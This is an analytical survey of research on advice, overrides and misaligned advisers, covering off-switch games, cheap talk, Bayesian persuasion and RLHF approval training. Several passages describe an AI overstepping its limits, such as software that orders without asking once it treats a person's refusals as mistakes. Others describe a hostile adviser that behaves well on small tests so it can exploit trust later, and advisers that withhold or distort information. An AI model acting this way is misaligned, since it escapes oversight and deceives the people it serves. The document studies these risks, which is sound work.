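A short research summary, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, reports a similar pattern in the forecasts of a large retailer. Managers who selectively overrode the predictive model could improve on it when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but they could do harm when stakeholder pressure and misaligned incentives influenced them. So managers in the same firm may override a model because they have better information or because they have different goals, though the summary doesn't report how often each occurs.

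Overrides were much rarer at Alibaba's warehouses, where packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages (Sun et al., 2022, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*). Sun and colleagues divide these departures into "information deviations", where the worker has a better solution than the algorithm, and "complexity deviations", where the worker dislikes carrying out the instructions exactly, can't, or chooses not to. Complexity deviations can come from packers who want exactly what the firm wants but can't see how the items fit into the box, as well as from packers whose goals differ from the firm's because they would rather save the effort.

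Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the recommendations for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. An adviser can therefore reduce overrides by predicting them, without knowing why they happen, though the firm might still want to know. If packers can't fit the items in the recommended box, training might help. If they are saving themselves effort, the new algorithm partly serves their goal, which the firm may or may not consider worthwhile.

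Choosing a box for one order is a very different decision from taking a product off the shelves, and a packer who disagrees with the algorithm has little at stake. The override rates, 71% for merchants and 6% for packers, therefore don't show that packers trust algorithms more.

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who could change the prescribed order of their work. Departures from this order raise the same question about motives as rejected AI recommendations do, although the order isn't advice from an AI system. Doctors tended to group similar cases and to prioritise cases they expected to finish quickly. Cases reached the doctors' queues at random, which helped the researchers estimate the effect of reordering. Reordering lowered productivity, and prioritising the quickest cases was especially harmful.

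Productivity rose when similar cases happened to come together but fell when doctors grouped them themselves, which suggests that departing from the set order took more time than repetition saved. This points to a reason for rejecting advice that is missing from the strawberry example. The doctors may have shared the hospital's goal and been right that repetition helps, but underestimated the time it takes to pick out similar cases. Their reordering also reduced productivity less as they gained experience, as you would expect if they were learning to do it better. But the study measured completion times, so it can't rule out that some doctors knew reordering would slow them down and wanted an easier day.

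### Inferring the goal from acceptances and refusals

An adviser that doesn't know a person's goal can try to learn it. It can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour. In the simplest form of this method, the learner watches someone who acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the cooperative version, the assistance game described earlier, partly because the best action for someone acting alone may be a poor way to teach the learner.

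Clara could teach the software in this way. Suppose a colleague helps with most of the unloading one morning, and she counts the rest as a loss of 38. The large order is then worth 120 − 38 = 82 to her, slightly more than the 80 she gets from the small one. She might still refuse it, giving up 2 today so that the software learns that unloading matters to her. If the software assumed she was thinking only of today, it would infer that she counted the unloading as a loss of more than 40. It would be less likely to infer this if it allowed for the possibility that she was teaching it.

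Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to an adviser. A soldier searches a series of buildings for gunmen. She can enter each one with an armoured robot, which keeps her safe but takes time, or without it. The adviser recommends whether to take the robot. The soldier's reward is minus a weighted sum of lost health and lost time, with weight w on health and 1 − w on time. The adviser doesn't know w.

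In their model, θ is the soldier's current trust in the adviser. She follows the recommendation with probability θ. Otherwise she decides for herself, and chooses the recommended action anyway with probability p. As in De Peuter and Kaski's model, p is higher the better that action looks to her. She therefore refuses with probability (1 − θ)(1 − p).

Like Dieckow and Murena's assistant, the adviser revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice. Suppose it assigns equal probability to w = 0.8 and w = 0.4. It recommends going in unprotected where the chance of a gunman is 70%, and an injury and the delay from using the robot each count as a loss of 10 before weighting. A soldier with w = 0.8 expects to lose 5.6 if she goes in unprotected and 2 if she uses the robot. Without a recommendation, she would go in unprotected about 3% of the time (with a κ of 1). A soldier with w = 0.4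 expects to lose 2.8 if she goes in unprotected and 6 if she uses the robot, so she would go in unprotected about 96% of the time.

If the soldier refuses, the probability that w = 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.96 whatever her level of trust θ, because the factor 1 − θ is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. If she accepts, the probability falls to 0.34 when θ is 0.5 but only to 0.48 when θ is 0.9, because someone that trusting would have accepted almost any recommendation. The adviser therefore learns less from each acceptance as trust grows.

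Refusals are this clear only because the model assumes that a person who ignores the advice chooses by her own reward weights. Distrust then leads to a refusal only when she would have preferred the other action anyway, or when she makes a mistake. Anna instead orders 20 boxes out of habit, and a learner using this model would probably infer that she disliked large deliveries. It would infer the same about Bea unless it allowed that she might have more information about demand than it had.

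### Experiments on learning a person's weights

Bhat and colleagues tested three versions of the adviser on students at the University of Michigan. The first assumed that the participant shared its weights. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict her trust and choices, but based its recommendations on its own weights. The third learned her weights and adopted them. Every participant completed three missions of 40 buildings, one with each version, in an order that varied between participants. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. After each building, participants reported their trust in the recommendations on a slider.

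In Experiment 1, with 30 participants, the adviser began with an estimate of people's weights derived from an earlier study of similar students doing the same task. In Experiment 2, with 24 different participants, it began with no such information and treated all weights as equally likely. The table gives the averages. Performance combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference each participant stated before the mission.

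| | Assumes its own weights | Learns her weights, keeps its own | Learns and adopts her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Experiment 1: agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 1: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Experiment 2: trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Experiment 2: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

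In Experiment 2, the adviser that adopted the participant's weights earned significantly more trust and agreement than the other two. Participants also reported a lower workload and less frustration, and thought they had performed better. Agreement rose from about 70% to 89% among the same people doing the same task. Learning the participant's weights without acting on them had almost no effect on trust. Because the researchers changed the adviser's goal directly, the experiment provides evidence that the field studies lack. It also shows that a person's adherence isn't a fixed trait, and that apparent low adherence can come partly from the adviser's weights.

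In Experiment 1, the three versions did about equally well, presumably because the adviser's starting estimate was already close to most participants' weights, so it had little to learn. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive version in future than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive version's small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

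The differences in performance were not statistically significant in either experiment. With 24 people and such varied scores, a real improvement of five or six points would have been hard to detect. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which reports the Experiment 2 data again, offers another explanation. Participants could see the chance of a gunman and the time each option would take, which was usually enough for them to decide on their own. They behaved much the same with all three versions, and only the adaptive adviser learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. On this reading, the adviser gained their trust by agreeing with them, and its advice had little effect on what they did. These experiments therefore can't settle whether learning a person's goal leads to better decisions. Testing that would require a task in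 which the adviser knows something important that the person can't see.

Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations for the 2024 paper and found that mismatched weights reduced trust mainly when gunmen were likely. When gunmen were unlikely, a person could trust an adviser whose weights were quite different from hers, because both would usually favour going in unprotected.

Matching weights didn't guarantee trust either. Trust was generally low when the simulated person and the adviser were both extremely cautious. Suppose both have w = 0.9 and the chance of a gunman is 30%. Going in unprotected has an expected loss of 2.7 and using the robot has a loss of 1, so the adviser is right to recommend the robot. But 70% of the buildings turn out to have no gunman, and each time the robot seems to have wasted a little time. The simulated person judges advice by its outcome, so she loses trust in an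 adviser that shares her goal and gives her the best available advice. An observer could easily mistake her later refusals for a difference in goals.

### A proposal that the person may veto

An adviser can put a specific proposal to the person and let her decide, instead of working out her goal from past choices. The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, models when a machine should do this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) restates it as follows. The machine can take an action immediately, wait for the person to approve or stop it, or switch itself off. Both receive the same payoff, u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Only the person knows u.

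Suppose a proposal is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts alone, the expected payoff is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she approves the proposal when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting therefore gains 4, entirely because of the machine's uncertainty about what she wants.

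Now suppose she gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the proposal is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10 \;-\; 0.4\,\varepsilon\cdot 10 \;=\; 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

This is more than 2 only if ε < 0.4. In general, if the proposal is good with probability q and the stakes are equal on both sides, waiting is better when ε < 1 − q, that is, when the person makes mistakes less often than the machine makes bad proposals. For example, a machine that is 95% sure of its proposal should wait only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

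An adviser that can't act only has to choose between making the proposal and keeping quiet. Silence is worth 0, so it should speak whenever 6 − 10ε is positive, which means whenever ε is below 0.6. With ε = 0.5, for example, a machine with the power to act would bypass her and earn 2, while an adviser would make its recommendation and earn 1. Designers give an adviser some of that power when they let a recommendation take effect automatically unless the person objects in time.

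Asking also has to take little or none of the person's time and attention. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave (2022) as finding that the main results of the original game depend on this. In the example, even a faultless verdict adds only 4, so if the time and attention each question took were worth more than that to the person, the machine should act without asking.

### Mistaken people and mistaken models

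In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and colleagues summarise simulations in which Milli and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that followed a person's literal orders with one that acted on its estimate of her preferences. If the person isn't fully rational, the best robot obeys her only when her orders are optimal and otherwise relies on its estimate. This is sensible as long as the estimate is sound, but when an order conflicts with the estimate, either the person or the estimate could be wrong.

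In a related result, Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine will always remain under the person's supervision if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, it remains under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. The example above shows why. A system that keeps only its best guess treats a proposal that is good with probability 0.6 as certainly good. It then values acting alone at 10 and waiting at 10 − 10ε, so it acts without waiting for anyone who ever makes a mistake. With ε = 0.1, it earns 2 on average, when waiting would have earned it 5.

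Benavoli and colleagues also describe how a person can look unreliable when she isn't. Some options are incomparable to her, such as the free country and the secure one in the previous section. If the system forces her to pick, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and the system will classify her choices as contradictory. If she approved the same proposal five times out of ten, it might estimate her error rate at one half and treat her verdicts as worthless, although she had made no mistakes. They therefore argue that such systems must allow for incomplete preferences.

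A model that leaves out part of the person's goal leads to the same failure. Suppose Clara's software could place orders itself, and its model of her goals included only profit. It can't represent her dislike of unloading alone, so it must treat all 30 of her refusals as mistakes. It rates the large order as the better choice every morning and calculates that her refusals only reduce profit, so it starts ordering 60 boxes without asking her. Profit rises from 108 to 120, but the average value to Clara falls from 108 to 69.

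More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because another thousand mornings would only increase the software's confidence that Clara is wrong 30% of the time. It could detect the problem by checking whether her supposed mistakes look random. They all fall on mornings when she is alone, and a tendency to make mistakes wouldn't explain that. But somebody has to give the software the rota and tell it to compare the mistakes against it. Until then, if Clara keeps refusing its recommendations, it is safer for the software to lower its confidence in its model of her goals as well as in her judgement.

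### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person has all the machine's information. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a machine with the same payoff as the person may sometimes do better by not asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs from running it are:

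| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running the code, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2, so she approves. The average payoff is 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run the code for version 1.0 without asking and ask only about the code for version 2.0, which yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from running the version 1.0 code on version 1.0 systems, which a user who didn't know which code she was approving would have refused.

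An assistant that can't run code can still use some of what it knows. If it proposes the code for version 2.0 and doesn't mention the other, the same user decisions give an average of 5/4 = 1.25, which is better than always asking. The assistant achieves this by limiting what the user gets to decide, as with the filtered lists in an earlier section.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine has no useful information beyond what the person has, it can always leave the decision to her without loss. If she has no useful information beyond what the machine has, it never needs to consult her. When each has useful information the other lacks, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine consult her less often in the best arrangement. Letting the two exchange short messages can have the same effect. Giving either side more information never lowers the best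 payoff they can achieve together, but a designer who gave users more information so that a system would consult them more could find that it consults them less.

The conflict disappears if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, because the person can then make every decision without any loss. In the example, the assistant only needs to add one line to each piece of code, stating the version it was written for. The user then approves the code exactly when it matches her system, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

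## What an adviser with a different goal recommends

An adviser whose goal differs from the decision maker's may achieve its own goal better by withholding or distorting information. When it does, the people who follow its advice most faithfully can suffer most.

### Two changes to the left/right example

In the left/right task, the user can go left for a safe reward of 0.5 or right to a second choice, where going right gives 1 and going left gives −1. When she ignores the advice, she goes left at the start and picks at random at the second choice. The two variants below are invented to illustrate what she gets from an adviser whose goal differs from hers.

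Suppose that the adviser earns 1 if she ends at −1 and nothing otherwise. It recommends right at the first choice and left at the second. She reaches the second choice with probability θ. Once there, she follows the advice with probability θ and loses 1, or picks at random and earns 0 on average. The two returns are

$$\text{person:}\quad \frac{1-\theta}{2}-\theta^2 \qquad\qquad \text{adviser:}\quad \theta\left(\theta+\frac{1-\theta}{2}\right)=\frac{\theta(1+\theta)}{2}$$

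Every increase in θ now helps the adviser and harms her. At θ = 0.4 she gets 0.14 and the adviser gets 0.28. At θ = 0.8 she gets −0.54 and the adviser gets 0.72.

Few real advisers want the worst for their users, so the second variant is milder. The adviser values the user's return exactly as she does, but it also collects a commission of 0.2 from a third party if she goes right at the first choice. At the second choice, it still recommends right. At the first, it compares the safe 0.5 with θ + 0.2, so it recommends right when θ is above 0.3, whereas an adviser without the commission would do so only when θ is above 0.5. Between those two values, the commission reduces her return by θ(1/2 − θ), which is 0.06 when θ is just above 0.3 and falls to zero at 0.5. Above 0.5, both advisers recommend right, so the commission doesn't reduce her return.

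The table shows the user's return from each kind of adviser.

| Adherence level θ | Shared objective | Commission of 0.2 | Opposed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that the return from optimal advice never falls as adherence rises. This holds for all three advisers, but for the last two, the return that never falls is the adviser's own. So raising adherence helps the user only when the two goals agree closely enough. With the commission, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers her return by 0.04, while raising it to 0.8 increases her return by 0.24. With the opposed adviser, any increase in θ harms her.

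The commission does limited damage because the adviser still aims to help the user do well at the second choice. A commission of 0.5 or more would make the adviser recommend right to every user at the start, but the most a user would lose is 0.0625, at θ = 0.25.

At θ = 0.8, all three advisers first recommend right. A person can detect the opposed adviser's different goal only at the second choice, and only if they already know which way is better there. They can't detect the goal of the adviser with the commission at that level of adherence, because it gives the same advice as a loyal adviser.

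### What a biased adviser can credibly say

These examples assume that the user follows a hostile adviser as readily as a loyal one. If she knew that the adviser wanted her to end at −1, she would do the opposite of what it recommended at the second choice. An adviser that expected this would recommend right, but if she expected that, she would follow the recommendation. In the only stable outcome, the recommendation gives her no information. Game theorists call a stable outcome an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

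Most advisers and decision makers have some interests in common, and Crawford and Sobel worked out how much an adviser can tell her in that case. Suppose a wholesaler supplies the ordering software for a fruit shop. The best order for the day is x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 boxes. The software knows x and the owner doesn't. It sends her a message, and she orders an amount a. Messages cost nothing to send and she can't check them, so economists call this *cheap talk*. With amounts in hundreds of boxes, so that x lies between 0 and 1, the payoffs are

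$$\text{owner:}\quad -(a-x)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{adviser:}\quad -(a-x-b)^2$$

The number b is the *bias*, and both sides know its value. With b = 0.05, the adviser always prefers an order five boxes larger than the one best for the shop.

The adviser can't credibly report x exactly. If the owner believed every figure, the adviser would add five boxes to it. If she subtracted five, it would add ten. Vague messages can be credible because the adviser can exaggerate them only by a large amount. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, the adviser divides the range of x into intervals and reveals only which interval x lies in.

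For this uniform, quadratic case, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out where the boundaries must lie. Call them t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of distinct messages. An owner who knows only that x lies between two neighbouring boundaries does best to order the midpoint. When x falls exactly on a boundary t_j, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. Its preferred order, t_j + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

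$$t_j+b=\frac12\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$$

so each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. The lengths have to add up to 1. If the first interval has length ℓ, then

$$N\ell+4b\,(0+1+\dots+(N-1))=N\ell+2N(N-1)b=1$$

The first interval must have a positive length, which is possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

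With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before it. This puts the boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. In boxes, the adviser can say "up to 13", "13 to 47" or "above 47", and the owner orders about 7, 30 or 73 respectively.

These messages are credible because the adviser gains nothing by lying. Suppose the best order for her is 10 boxes and the adviser prefers 15. It would say "15" if she would believe it. But the truthful message leads her to order 7, which is 8 fewer than the adviser prefers, and the next message up leads her to order 30, which is 15 more than it prefers.

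The table shows how quickly communication becomes coarser as the bias grows. The last column is the square root of the owner's average squared error.

| Bias | Maximum number of messages | Boxes covered by the vaguest message | Typical error in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 box | 7 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 boxes | 3 | 53 | 13 |
| 12 boxes | 2 | 74 | 19 |
| 20 boxes | 2 | 90 | 25 |
| 25 boxes or more | 1 | 100 | 29 |

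With a bias of a single box, the adviser has only seven messages, and the highest covers every order from 74 boxes upwards. Once b exceeds 1/4, the adviser can't credibly send even two different messages, so the owner does best to order 50 boxes every day, although both sides would still like bigger orders on better days.

The adviser's bias increases its own loss. In any equilibrium, its average loss is the owner's average loss plus b². When b = 0.05, the adviser's average loss is 0.0184. If it could make the owner believe the exact truth, it would lose only b², or 0.0025, less than a seventh as much.

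For any bias there is also an equilibrium in which the owner ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative. Economists call this *babbling*. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages before they know x, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will settle on it. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

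### An adviser that commits to a rule in advance

The owner is suspicious because the adviser can choose its message after seeing x. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied an adviser that instead commits beforehand to a rule for what it will reveal in each situation. The person knows the rule and can rely on it. This model is called *Bayesian persuasion*, and *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) names it and cheap talk as the two foundational models behind its own work on advisers that may be misaligned.

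In the fruit shop, an adviser that could commit to a rule would commit to telling the owner x exactly. Whatever rule it adopts, her orders are right on average, so its loss is again hers plus b². It can't change b², so it does best by making her loss as small as possible. This is true even when b is above 1/4 and nothing it said without the commitment would be credible.

Commitment doesn't always help the person. The strawberry manager earns 80 every day from the small order, and prefers the large one (240 on a busy day, −160 on a quiet one) only if the chance of a busy day is above 60%. Suppose 30% of days are busy, the adviser knows which ones, and it earns a fee for every large order. Without commitment, it would recommend the large order every day, so she would ignore its advice, place the small order and earn 80.

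Now let it commit to recommending the large order on every busy day and on two out of every seven quiet days. Over 100 days, it makes the recommendation on 30 busy days and 20 quiet ones, so it is right 60% of the time, and she is just willing to follow it. (A slightly lower rate of false recommendations would make her strictly prefer to.) The adviser now gets its fee on half of all days, when it previously got nothing. She earns

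$$0.3\times240-0.2\times160+0.5\times80=80$$

on average, exactly what she earned by ignoring it. A fully honest adviser would have brought her 128. The adviser chose the rule that gave it the most large orders she would accept, and this used up the whole value of its information. She believes the recommendations, and is right to, but gains nothing from them.

The fruit shop's adviser wants larger orders when demand is higher, as the owner does, whereas the strawberry shop's adviser wants a large order whatever the demand.

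Whether an AI adviser can commit in the required sense is debatable. A developer could fix the software's rule, publish it and let outsiders check that the software follows it. But the user would need to understand the rule, and a later update could change it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap talkers because they give advice after seeing the relevant information and no externally verified policy binds them.

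### Good advice as an investment

So far the decision maker has known what the adviser wants. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. An adviser can show that it is reliable only by giving accurate and valuable information over time, so even a disloyal adviser has a reason to behave well for a while. The theory also describes when such an adviser gains more by exploiting its reputation.

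Suppose a person faces two decisions, each between two options that look equally good to her. She gains the stake if she picks the right option and loses it if she picks the wrong one. The stake is 1 in the first decision and 10 in the second. Her adviser knows the right option both times. She believes there is a 0.6 probability that the adviser is loyal and always names the right option, and a 0.4 probability that it is hostile and gains whatever she loses.

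A hostile adviser that lies in the first decision gains 1, but she finds out and ignores its advice in the second. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1 but keeps her trust, then gains 10 by lying. It therefore begins with good advice. She knows this, so she learns nothing from a correct first answer and still puts the probability of loyalty at 0.6. She follows the second recommendation anyway because her expected gain from it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Over both decisions, she expects to gain 3 from having the adviser, but she loses 9 if it is hostile.

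If the second stake were only 1.5, the hostile adviser would gain 0.5 by waiting, so it would lie at once. A correct first answer would then prove that the adviser was loyal. In this example, a hostile adviser waits whenever the second stake is more than twice the first. So if a company tests an adviser on small decisions before relying on it for large ones, a hostile adviser has reason to pass the test.

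The result also depends on her initial trust. If she began with a probability of 0.4 that the adviser is loyal, she would ignore the second recommendation unless the first had made her more confident. In equilibrium, a hostile adviser then tells the truth in the first decision two times out of three, and a correct answer raises her probability to 0.5. The adviser's record is informative in this case because a hostile adviser sometimes answers the first decision wrongly, which reveals that it is hostile.

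The calculation assumes an adviser that plans for both decisions and knows how she will react to the first. An adviser that considered only the current decision would lie at the first opportunity. As with the time horizons discussed earlier, disloyalty may be easier to detect in a short-sighted adviser.

### What learning algorithms do in these games

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model chooses its messages by reasoning about what the decision-maker will conclude from them. Many AI systems learn from feedback instead, and economists have tested whether such systems learn to send the same messages.

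Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, model the adviser as a Q-learning algorithm. They have in mind systems such as Airbnb's price suggestions to hosts. In each round the algorithm observes the state, one of a set of evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and sends a message. It usually sends one that has earned high rewards in that state but occasionally picks one at random. The decision maker always knows the algorithm's current messaging rule and chooses the response that is best for her now, without trying to train it.

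When the algorithm and the decision maker share an objective, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the algorithm uses one message slightly more often in a certain state. The decision maker's response to that message moves slightly towards that state, which raises the algorithm's reward for sending it there, so the algorithm uses it still more. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 possible states, any rule the algorithm settles on delivers at least 98% of the benefit that full information would bring. In 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, the result was always between 98% and 99.7%.

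It never reached 100% in those runs, even when the algorithm started out fully truthful, because the algorithm sometimes sent random messages. A decision maker who hears "0.1" knows that the algorithm may have sent it by accident in some other state, so she responds with something closer to the middle. The algorithm learns to correct for her caution by sending an even more extreme message, and several extreme states end up sharing one message. An adviser can therefore learn to exaggerate even when it has the same goal as the decision maker. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always avoided this.

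Calvano and colleagues prove that the algorithm can't settle on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria if the bias b is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. It could settle only close to an equilibrium, so its messages never stop changing. In the simulations, the algorithm sent the same message, or one of a few, for all the highest states. Below them, its messages revealed the state almost exactly, but it kept switching each state to the message it had used for a higher one. Eventually it sent the lowest message only by accident, and the decision maker then read that message as meaning an average state. The algorithm began sending it for states near the middle, and the rotation continued.

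Both sides earned more during this endless inflation than in the best equilibrium. The algorithm always has an incentive to exaggerate a little more, but it learns slowly, and the decision maker already knows what its messages currently mean. This slow learning seems to act as a weak form of commitment. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a biased company could have reason to let such an algorithm make its recommendations even if it could calculate the best equilibrium.

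The algorithm doesn't have full commitment, and Calvano and colleagues give two reasons why it can't engage in Bayesian persuasion. First, to find a better disclosure rule, it would have to see how the decision maker responds to a changed rule, but she can't tell an experiment from an ordinary message, so she responds to both in the same way. Second, the algorithm learns about each state separately and ignores how changing its messages in one state affects what they mean in the others.

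How much the decision maker benefits depends heavily on whether she keeps up with the changes. A host who worked out last month how much to adjust a price suggestion may be making the wrong adjustment today. Calvano and colleagues find similar results when the decision maker learns faster than the algorithm, but they conjecture that if she learned more slowly, communication would become less informative and might collapse into babbling. They plan to test this in experiments with people.

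*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) uses learning algorithms for both sides. The state takes one of six values, the receiver chooses among eleven actions, and the bias ranges from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 simulations at each level. The algorithms settle, nearly always on an equilibrium, and communicate less as the bias grows. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Below 0.1, complete honesty is an equilibrium because the six values are widely spaced, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was almost zero.

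The two papers report different results on whether messages settle down when there is a bias. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the receiver learns by the same gradual trial and error as the sender, whereas the decision maker in the other paper always knows the current rule. The papers also differ in the number of states and in how random experimentation fades. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

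In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender did better. This can't happen in equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore what it hears. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect it happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

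None of these algorithms could carry out the hostile adviser's plan of building up trust first, because their choice of message doesn't depend on earlier rounds and every round has the same stakes. They therefore provide evidence about bias but not about reputation.

### How people play these games

The equilibria require a lot of the person receiving the advice. The fruit shop's owner has to know how likely each value of x is, how large the bias is and how the adviser chooses its messages. She also has to draw the right statistical conclusion from each message and expect the adviser to rely on this. If there are several equilibria, she and the adviser have to play the same one. The theory also assumes that nobody minds lying.

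Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory in the laboratory with human senders and receivers. The senders' messages revealed more about the true state than the most informative equilibrium allows, and the receivers relied on them more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to what that equilibrium predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among participants in Taiwan, in games with three and five possible states.

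Both pairs of researchers attribute the results to limits on how far ahead people think. Hsieh and Wang sort their participants into *level-k* types, where k is the number of steps of reasoning a person takes. In the fruit shop, a level-0 sender who sees that the best order is 40 boxes says "40", and a level-0 receiver orders the number in the message. A level-1 sender with a bias of five boxes expects to be believed and so says "45". A receiver who expects this exaggeration subtracts five. A sender who reasons one step further expects the subtraction and says "50".

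All these senders give exact figures, so their messages are far more informative than "13 to 47". Anyone who knows how much the sender exaggerates can work out the true figure. Errors occur when the owner misjudges the exaggeration. An owner who trusts an exaggerated "45" orders five boxes too many, and one who discounts an honest "40" orders five too few.

An owner who always orders what the adviser says can do better than she would in the best equilibrium, even if the adviser exploits her trust by always naming the order it prefers. Her order is then too large by b every day, so with a bias of five boxes she is always off by five. In the best equilibrium between two perfectly rational players, her typical error would be 13. Complete trust does better than that equilibrium for every bias in the table up to 25 boxes, and better than ignoring the adviser until the bias reaches about 29. A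 person can therefore lose more from the vague advice her suspicion causes than from the bias itself.

This works because the bias is a fixed amount and the adviser still wants larger orders on busier days. In the left/right example with the opposed adviser, a user who trusts the adviser completely gets −1. The owner can't tell from the advice alone which situation she is in. Trusting the adviser would also be a mistake if the constant bias were 40 boxes.

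The excess honesty may not last either. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming*, two senders, each with private preferences, advised the same receiver at once. The senders again revealed more than theory predicts while consistently exaggerating, but their exaggeration grew over time and communication began to break down. Receivers can also make mistakes. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite human experiments in which receivers gave too much weight to biased messages and others in which they discounted useful information too heavily.

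In laboratory studies, the experimenter often tells receivers how the sender gets paid. The owner of a real fruit shop may not know that her software has a bias, let alone that it amounts to five boxes. If she assumes the software shares her goal, a small bias will do her little harm and she may never notice it, but if she wrongly suspects a large one, she will ignore good advice.

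## Evidence from language-model advisers

A person who asks a chatbot for advice is in much the same position as the fruit shop's owner, because she can't tell from its answers what its training rewarded. Researchers can find out more by changing the training or the instructions and measuring how the advice changes. When the advice serves her badly, its errors should differ by cause. If the system promotes someone else's goal, they should lean towards that party's interest. If its training rewarded scores on a poor measure of her goal, they should lean towards whatever raises those scores. Ordinary mistakes should overrate some options and underrate others.

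### Training on approval

A language model starts by learning to predict text, an objective that has little to do with giving good advice. Developers then adjust it, commonly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which in its standard form works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the answer she prefers.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer.
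4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Developers train for approval along with other targets, such as written principles. The approval target matters for advice because people usually judge advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *RLHS* that, to their knowledge, existing schemes for training advice chatbots on feedback collect users' views of the conversation and not of its consequences.

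Such a rating is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. At best, it tells the developer what she expects to gain. Simplifying the notation of Liang and colleagues, we can compare that with a rating that takes the outcome into account:

$$\text{before the outcome:}\ \sum_s p_{\text{chat}}(s)\,U(s) \qquad\quad \text{with hindsight:}\ \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

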